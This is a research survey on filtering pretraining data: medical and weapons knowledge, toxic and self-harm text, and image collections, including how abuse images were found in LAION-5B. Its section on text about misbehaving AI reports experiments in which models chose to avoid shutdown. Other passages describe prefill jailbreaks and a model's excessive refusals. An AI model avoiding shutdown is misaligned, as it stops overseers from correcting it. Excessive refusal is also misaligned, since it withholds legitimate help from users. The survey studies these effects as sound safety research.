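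A classifier that marks tokens must consider the words on both sides of each one, because "virus", for example, can be a medical or a computing term. To label examples, Rathi and Radford used an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one that responds to drug research. They marked tokens that strongly activated several medical features, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

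They measured the effect on medical text as a compute slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Token replacement gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

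The second figure is uncertain. Their smallest models had 61 million parameters. If the training data grew in proportion to model size, as is usual, they used about 1/870 as much computation as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to be an extrapolation well beyond the models they trained. Loss also falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss becomes a very large ratio of computation.

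Other tests support the ranking, though not necessarily the exact ratio. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. On everyday health questions, token filtering made answers much worse than document filtering did. Token filtering also slightly reduced knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Token replacement was also harder to undo. Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The token-replacement model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearning model. That gap is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found between filtering and other safeguards, though the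 two teams used different subjects, models and comparison methods.

Teaching a model to refuse questions about a subject might be hard if the model knows nothing about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token replacement refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

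Rathi and Radford think token replacement makes the task easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer who removed two subjects might struggle to teach the model different rules for each.

### Whether filtering works on larger models

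Filtering seems to make a bigger difference as models grow. Rathi and Radford saw this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 5 billion in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. As their models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions widened on removed subjects and stayed small on the rest.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen with scale even as the filtered models get better at the subject removed from their training data. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it between 8 million and 3 billion parameters.

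*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from the exercises used in later training. The model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

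Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters, 600 times as many as the largest model Roland and colleagues trained. The model's size could explain the modest effect, but the subject could also be a reason. Finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing and correcting programs, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing documents about attacks leaves most of the ability to find flaws in place.

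Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models. A large model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a related open question, whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. It also mentions a filtering attempt that was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Developers often don't say how much data they filtered, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

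According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it covers a broad field of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as being abusive doesn't depend on any particular fact. Removing the right documents can therefore keep a model from learning the facts without having the same effect on abusive behaviour.

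### Models of DNA and proteins

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Like language models, they are trained to predict missing or upcoming parts of a sequence, and biologists use them to study the effects of mutations. Developers of several such open-weight models have left out sequences from certain viruses from the training data.

In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measures how robust data filtering is. They applied it to Evo 2, a DNA model trained without sequences from viruses that infect humans. After 50 steps of further training on sequences from related viruses, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, the model predicted the excluded sequences about as well as some harmless sequences from its original training data.

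Evo 2 had some of the ability from the start. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on Evo 2's internal activity, without changing Evo 2, and used it to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. It did about as well as a similar test on ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses. Evo 2's predictions still had a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured mutation effects, which the researchers consider far too low for reliable misuse.

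Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of ESM-2 to see exactly what filtering removed, which comparing Evo 2 with a different model can't show. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

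Filtering might be weaker here than in text for several reasons. Related viruses have similar sequences because they descend from common ancestors, so a model can infer much about an excluded virus from its relatives. A specific laboratory fact is less likely to follow from other facts in a corpus. The tests also differ, since BioRiskEval measures how well a model predicts sequences and mutations, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. Suitable sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably exclude the effort of finding them from their estimate. Collecting good text on a weapons subject may take much more work.

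However, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those groups, and learning from other families didn't make up for the missing data. This can be consistent with Evo 2's quick recovery if models can learn about a virus from its close relatives but not from distant ones. The difference between sequence and text models also looks smaller in money than in training steps. Restoring the largest protein model cost about as much as Maiwald and colleagues' estimate for undoing the filter on the 6.9-billion-parameter text model.

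### The argument over biology and chemistry

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company didn't consider filtering the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He accepts its main advantage, which is that a model without dangerous knowledge would be safe even if someone stole it or got past its refusals. But he reports that removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do, and that removing more had mixed results. Going further would probably have meant deleting so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists, and he doubts the reduction in risk would justify this.

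Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. A model that can search the web and read papers doesn't need to remember what is in them. Anthropic also tried filtering data related to that kind of research, but this didn't provide enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers that check conversations while people use the model, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them. Wei leaves open the possibility that filtering might suit other risks where little of the dangerous text has legitimate uses.

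Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, replied that Wei's account lacks the details needed to judge it. Wei didn't say whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks. Wei also left unclear whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

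O'Brien asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In his team's experience, replacing the flagged text with more general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. This suggests that filtering need not ruin a model's biology at the level of a college exam. It helps research scientists less, because they may need the papers that the filter removed, which introductory biology can't replace.

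The published results are compatible with both positions. The 2.9-point drop in Chen and colleagues' experiment could fairly be called small. O'Brien's team found a larger effect, but their strong filter removed one document in twelve, and all of their models were far less capable than commercial systems.

O'Brien's strongest point is that keeping weapons knowledge out of open-weight models may be worthwhile even if the protection is incomplete, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot control how people run it. Anthropic, by contrast, can monitor conversations with Claude. By autumn 2026, however, O'Brien was worried that his work had made filtering look too good. In 2025 he and his colleagues had argued that a model adds little if a person could find and read the same passage directly. He no longer finds this reassuring, because models now help people carry out long technical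 tasks as well as answer questions. He therefore wants developers to invest in safeguards that survive retraining and prevent a model from reasoning about dangerous material it is given.

For companies that keep control of their models, he suggested training one filtered model that nearly everyone would use, then training a copy of it on the removed text. Only registered users, such as biologists, would have access to the copy. This would avoid pretraining twice, but the company would still have to run a separate model for a small group.

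Roland and colleagues' method produces one model that can run with or without sensitive knowledge. They add a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on ordinary text updates the main weights as usual. Training on virology always updates the virology modules but updates the main weights only part of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the modules. The developer can switch these modules off for the public and leave them on for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible combinations of subjects switched on or off.

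In an 800-million-parameter model, switching off a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with a small amount of further training. Modules worked far better than filtering when some of the sensitive text was unlabeled, which is useful because every classifier misses some sensitive text. Before releasing the weights openly, a developer would have to delete the modules, since anyone with the complete model could switch them back on.

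Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either modules or filtering to separate them cleanly.

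## Sexual, hateful and self-harm text: delete, rewrite or keep

Developers filter sexual, hateful and self-harm text mostly to change how a model behaves, whereas they filter weapons text to limit what it knows. A chatbot shouldn't produce racial abuse, but it should recognise abuse when a moderator asks about a comment, and it should notice when a user hints at suicide. A model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know, as Rathi and Radford showed with health questions, but a person in distress needs a better answer than a refusal.

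Several experiments suggest that deleting all sexual, hateful and self-harm text makes a model worse at recognising it, and sometimes less safe. Developers can instead rewrite the text, add examples of good responses, or keep the text and mark it as harmful. They still have to delete illegal material.

### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age and sources of the text and how it was filtered. For the toxicity tests, they scored C4 documents with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, and how well it detected toxic text after further training on labelled examples. The table shows percentage changes from a model trained on unfiltered text.

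| Text removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on the C4 blocklist | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also lowered detection scores the most. Nearly all of that drop was on DynaHate, a collection of hateful posts that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on one part of DynaHate fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on an easier test fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. The blocklist reduced toxic output about as much as the 0.7 threshold did, but removed 50% more text.

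Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to select the text to remove and to score the models' output, so the fall in toxic output may partly reflect what Perspective detects. They also warn that the filtered models may have answered questions worse simply because they had less training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the answers.

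Perspective scores explicit text together with insults and threats, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing sexual text. A related experiment gives some indication of that effect by leaving books out of the Pile, another open corpus. Books had the most profanity and sexual content, but also well-edited prose. Without them, toxic output fell by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

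### Why some toxic text can make correction easier

These 2023 tests of toxic output used models that had no post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether correcting a model afterwards changes the trade-off. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained two models on each mixture.

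They tried several corrections, including a prompt asking for respectful language, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model generates text. Each cell gives the output's toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100, then the loss on ordinary web text.

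| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 3.23 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the C4 model but ended up less toxic under every correction shown. Strong steering reduced its toxicity score to 2.6 but badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text, so weak steering is the better comparison. Weak steering did much less damage and still made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the C4 model. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the 4chan text helped only a little: toxicity was 37.6 with it and 39.3 without it.

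Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Each v has length 1, so E is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along that concept's direction. In a tiny artificial model, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced the overlap.

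The evidence that this happens in a real language model is weaker. Simple classifiers trained to spot toxic text from the models' internal activity were only about one point more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan text. A few parts of that model became noticeably better at separating toxic text, and steering acts on the best of them.

This experiment doesn't justify leaving a crawl unfiltered. The benefit of steering peaked at 10% 4chan data, but Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate and violence on only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages, so reaching 10% would mean deliberately adding abusive text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without steering, and would then get the more toxic version.

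### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed a way to use harmful pages without training on them unchanged. They applied it to a model called SafeLM, with 1.7 billion parameters:

1. Two classifiers score each page from 0 (safe) to 5. The higher score counts, so that fewer harmful pages slip through.
2. A language model rewrites pages that score 1 to 3, adding context about why the subject is sensitive. It uses formats such as a podcast or a classroom lesson.
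3. Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative.
4. The language model turns those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, which the researchers call moral education.
5. Software inserts a warning token at random points in unsafe text, at 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, it drafts several continuations at once, and the software discards the half that are most likely to lead to the warning token.

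Rewriting can lose facts. In an example from Maini and colleagues, a page describing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, was rewritten as a conversation between a parent and child. The excerpt they print includes neither the city nor the year. A developer who rewrites history pages should check that names, places and dates survive.

Changing less of the page reduces this risk. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues rewrite only the toxic passages and try to preserve their meaning. Training GPT2-XL, an older model, on text cleaned this way cut its probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a general language model, if it is capable enough, can do such rewriting without a specialised toxicity detector.

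Maini and colleagues tested which steps mattered by adding them one at a time and counting how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens as well | 8.4% |

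They took these measurements after post-training the models to refuse harmful requests and then training them further on school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost all harmful requests. Even harmless further training can weaken refusals, and the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% shows that SafeLM's refusals survived it better. Introducing the warning token only in post-training left the rate at about 30%.

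Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe, which is the most direct evidence against deletion. But that filter also removed mildly concerning pages, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer deleted only the worst ones.

### Later tests of these methods

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is from the same research group. It compares models pretrained on safe text, with the other material added from the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Before post-training, the model that saw only safe text was again the least safe. Adding the material after 20% or 60% usually worked best with ordinary text generation, while adding it from the start worked best when software used the warning token to discard drafts. General ability hardly changed, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2%.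 A later start also meant less safety text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

Even a small amount of safety text near the end of pretraining may help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that adding this text reduced the later erosion of refusals from 51.2 to 35.7 on one test and from 11.8 to 7.2 on another. One pass over 219 million tokens did nearly as well as repeating them to fill 500 million. Nearly a fifth of the prompts in a third test also appeared in the safety text, so the researchers removed those prompts before scoring.

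Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), an outside group, found SafeLM much less robust. In *Beyond Safe Data*, they compared it with a model that had only ordinary safety post-training. Both models refused nearly all direct requests, but attackers could often get past either one, for example by writing the first few characters of the answer themselves. After further training on harmful examples, SafeLM complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. It still complied with more than 60% when the warning token was used to discard drafts.

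SafeLM also scored 13.1% on an instruction-following test, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary model. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusals. Maini and colleagues had not found excessive refusals in their own test of harmless requests that sound harmful. The two models had different post-training data, so SafeLM's pretraining may not be the cause.

The same outside group proposes a different kind of tag. Software divides pretraining text into passages of about 100 words and adds a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one. The model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the verdict is unsafe. When an attacker wrote the start of the answer, an ordinary model complied with 64.2% of harmful requests. Adding verdicts only in post-training reduced this to 17.7%, and adding them in pretraining as well reduced it to 7.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came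 from post-training. The method fails against attackers who control both the further training and how the model runs; they succeeded 79.5% of the time.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested why deletion might fail, using made-up medicines and effects. They removed every statement that went from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it, but kept ordinary statements about drugs' side effects. The model could infer the reverse connection from these, and attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. When the harmful statements were rewritten as warnings instead, attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of those questions were about side effects the model had never seen. The models had only 135 million parameters, but the problem is realistic because a safety leaflet and a harmful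 instruction can contain the same fact.

### Self-harm text

Researchers have published very little on how self-harm text in pretraining affects a model. Mendu and colleagues measured how common it is, but left training a model on the filtered text to future work. Maini and colleagues list physical harm, fraud and harassment among the harms their refusal dialogues cover, but do not name self-harm. Deciding how best to treat each kind of self-harm page is therefore a judgement based on experiments with other harmful text.

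Pages that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it are the strongest candidates for deletion. Rewriting them is risky because the new version may still explain the method. A developer could replace them with dialogues in which the assistant withholds the details, responds with concern and directs the person to help. The tests of SafeLM count harmful answers, so they don't measure whether a model responds well to someone in distress.

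Personal accounts of self-harm need more care. Many describe despair or recovery without encouraging others to harm themselves, and a model trained without them might miss indirect references to suicide. It makes sense to keep these accounts, but remove passages that describe methods and redact details that identify the writer.

A classifier designed to find people at risk is the wrong tool for choosing which text to delete. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) distinguishes danger to the person who wrote a post from harm to its readers. A desperate message may show that its writer is in danger without harming anyone who reads it. The paper's guidelines, developed by medical professionals for moderating online content, sort posts into illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated to suicide. A developer would therefore have to test these categories on a pretraining corpus.

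**Prevention advice** should stay as it is, so developers need to protect it from their word lists.

**Clinical text**, including material on overdoses and injuries, should also stay. Someone could misuse some of these facts, but the experiment with artificial medicines suggests that removing them all would make a model much worse at answering legitimate medical questions. Post-training is a better place to deal with misuse.

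### Text about AI systems that misbehave

A web corpus also contains science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites the possible explanation that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out one of them as the assistant.

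Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model with some additional training. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. The other two were trained on all the data plus synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved badly in one version's synthetic text and well in the other's. The synthetic text made up about 1% of the training tokens.

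Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match some of the questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
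| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The unfiltered model chose the good action only a little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and none on the held-back questions. Adding good examples had a far larger effect than deletion, and this effect carried over to situations that the synthetic documents didn't cover.

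The difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, similar to the result with 4chan text.

Developers can add good examples late in pretraining. Without that prompt, post-trained models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time if they had seen the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, and 13.2% of the time if they had seen them throughout. Tice and colleagues mixed the late examples with an equal amount of earlier training text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses the same proportion with larger models and calls it standard practice.

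The additions lowered average performance on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in other contexts. Choosing between two written options is also a limited test, because it measures what a model predicts an AI would do, not how the model itself would act during a long task. Still, for a developer worried about this kind of text, the evidence better supports adding good examples than deleting a tenth of the corpus.

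### Options for each kind of text

Experiments on general toxicity and on text about AI give developers some guidance. For sexual and self-harm text, the evidence for deleting, rewriting or keeping it is mostly indirect.

| Content | Reasonable options | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Delete, but protect sex education and fiction | Indirect: Longpre and colleagues found that leaving out books hurt question answering |
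| Hateful text | Keep some, with tags or added context; avoid very strict filters | Longpre and colleagues on detection; Li, Chen and colleagues on correction; Maini and colleagues on rewriting and tags |
| Self-harm instructions and encouragement | Delete; add supportive responses | Indirect: Maini and colleagues on refusals of other harmful requests |
| Personal accounts of self-harm | Keep; remove methods and identifying details | Categories in *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*; no pretraining test |
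| Suicide prevention advice | Keep unchanged | No pretraining test |
| Clinical text on self-harm | Keep; handle misuse in post-training | Indirect: Li, Tang and colleagues on artificial medicines |
| AI systems misbehaving | Keep; add examples of good behaviour | Tice and colleagues, in models with 6.9 billion parameters |

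## Cleaning image collections

Many language models also accept images, which they learn to interpret by training on images paired with captions. Cleaning an image collection has the same aims as cleaning text, but most of the work requires different tools. Software can't search a photograph for words on a blocklist, and two copies of the same photograph can be quite different files. A collection may also contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which developers must remove but usually may not look at.

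### Where captioned images come from

In a common design, one part of the model turns a picture into a series of vectors. The language model takes these vectors as input alongside text tokens and learns to predict the caption. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to produce a picture from a caption.

Most captions in web collections are alt text, the short description that a web page stores for people who can't see an image. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers built CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They searched Common Crawl pages for images with alt text, downloaded the images, and removed exact duplicates and pairs that classifiers flagged as explicit. Alt text is often poor. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22% of images have none, and 11% of existing descriptions are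 useless, such as "blank". Many site owners write alt text to attract search engines.

Developers often use CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that don't match. OpenAI trained this model on 400 million pairs to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Developers compute the cosine similarity between the two embeddings in each pair and drop pairs that score below a threshold. The usual filter for CommonPool keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. LAION, a non-profit organisation, used a cut-off of 0.28 for the English captions in LAION-5B, its collection of more than five billion pairs.

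LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that about 30% of the addresses his team checked were already dead. As a result, nobody can reconstruct exactly which images an earlier model was trained on.

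### Hashes, embeddings and classifiers

Identical image files have identical cryptographic hashes, just as identical documents do. But websites routinely resize and compress pictures, so most copies of a popular photograph will have different hashes.

A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like. A simple version shrinks the image to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 64 bits. Resizing the image changes few of those bits, so deduplication software treats two images as copies if their hashes differ by no more than a set number of bits. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's service for finding known child sexual abuse material, uses a more elaborate perceptual hash.

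| Tool | What it finds | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Identical files | Resized or compressed copies |
| Perceptual hash | Pictures that look almost the same | Heavily edited copies |
| Image embedding | Pictures with a similar subject or appearance | Confuses copies with similar pictures |
| Explicit-content classifier | Pictures that resemble its labelled examples | Confuses harmless nudity with pornography |

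Either kind of hash can also check images against a list of known illegal ones. Embeddings and classifiers can find illegal images that aren't on the list, but they make more mistakes.

### Copied pictures in DALL-E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* is an early, detailed account of image cleaning. DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Earlier internal versions sometimes reproduced training images, a problem OpenAI calls regurgitation. To measure it, OpenAI generated pictures from 50,000 training captions, ranked them by similarity to the corresponding training images, and inspected the closest matches by hand.

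A few hundred of the images, less than 1%, were copies. Almost all the copies were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the same clock face appeared showing one o'clock, two o'clock and three o'clock.

To find the duplicates, OpenAI compared only images in the same cluster, a shortcut that developers also use for text. In a test on a small subset with 1,024 clusters, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs. OpenAI then clustered the images five times, each time using a different random sample to set the cluster boundaries, and found 97%. If the misses had been independent, five attempts would have found more than 99.9%, so some pairs must be hard to catch whatever the cluster boundaries.

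Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the images. OpenAI worried that the model might need pictures such as the clocks to learn how to show different times, but human judges slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data. When OpenAI repeated the test with the same 50,000 captions, it found no copies, even after comparing each output with the whole training set. The true rate of copying could still be as high as about 6 in 100,000 for captions like these.

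### How a filter changed the share of women

OpenAI also used classifiers to filter out violent and sexual images. It started with a few hundred examples of each category and counterexamples, then had people label more images to improve the classifiers. They labelled images that the current classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms, and images that OpenAI found by searching for pictures similar to those the classifier had missed.

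OpenAI chose a final threshold that favoured recall, reasoning that a developer can add images later but can't easily make a model forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained one model on the original data and another on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit content, but its images for the prompt "a ceo" showed almost only men. The other model's images also showed more men than women, but the imbalance was smaller. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data contained more sexualised pictures of women than of men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

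It corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose half of a collection shows dogs and half shows cats, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats:

1. Dogs now make up one third of the filtered collection.
2. A new classifier sees equal numbers of images from the original and filtered collections, and estimates the probability p that an image came from the original.
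3. For a dog, p is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333), or 0.6. For a cat, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.667), or 0.43.
4. Each image gets the weight p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats.
5. A dog picture now counts twice as much as a cat picture, which restores the even split.

OpenAI kept the new classifier simple so that it would respond to broad categories of images rather than learn the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values.

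Reweighting can only give more weight to images that remain after filtering. If a filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding, reweighting could not make up for the loss.

### Whom caption matching excludes

A filter can shift the balance between groups even if it isn't designed to remove sexual content. Hong and colleagues applied the CLIP filter to a 12.8-million-pair sample of CommonPool and compared what it kept with what it discarded. The filter discarded pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" much more often than pairs whose captions contained other identity words. It also discarded more pairs from websites outside Western countries.

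Language explains part of this, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. The filter kept 48% of English pairs and 30% of all pairs, which would raise the English share of the collection from about 36% to 57%. But some differences between Western and other countries remained when Hong and colleagues looked only at English text.

Researchers used software to guess the person's gender in pictures with one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The filter favoured young women and older men. In a separate analysis, it discarded images associated with Asian faces most often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces.

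These labels are guesses, and face software makes more mistakes with some groups than others. The study also can't show that CLIP rejected a pair because of who was in it, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careless alt text. Either way, a model trained on the filtered data is trained on fewer images of those groups.

Hong and colleagues also found explicit material that had passed CommonPool's earlier filter. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from websites that an internet security company classed as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsuitable. Of these, 211 had sexually explicit captions. CLIP filtering removed all but 11 of the 211, although it was not designed to do so. That would leave about 350,000 such pairs in the full collection, but an estimate based on so few examples could easily be off by half. Some captions contained words such as "schoolgirl",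 but the researchers did not view the images.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had warned about LAION's data in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which searched LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Of the images whose captions contained "Desi", a term for people of South Asian origin, 34% had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. LAION's own labels marked only 164 of these 11,782 images as explicit and 9,327 as unlikely to be explicit. The list of sexual words was crude and included "hot" and "adult", so some of the images were probably innocent.

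In December 2023, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B. As he explained to Hendrix, his team combined several methods:

1. It selected the images that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched and checked the images, so Stanford never downloaded them.
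2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could view the images and weed out mistakes.
3. It used the embeddings of confirmed images to find similar ones, which gave PhotoDNA hundreds of thousands of new candidates.
4. It ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on images that PhotoDNA had not matched. The Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
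5. It compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US reporting centre.

404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. Thiel thought the full number was probably at least 30% larger because of the dead links, and he guessed it was two to five times what the team had found.

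LAION had tried to filter out such images by using a model to compare each picture with a list of unwanted words. Some of the words were badly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal concept that a model can't easily recognise in a picture. In Thiel's view, LAION could have removed all the known images while assembling the collection if it had worked with a child-safety organisation.

### Removing 2,236 links

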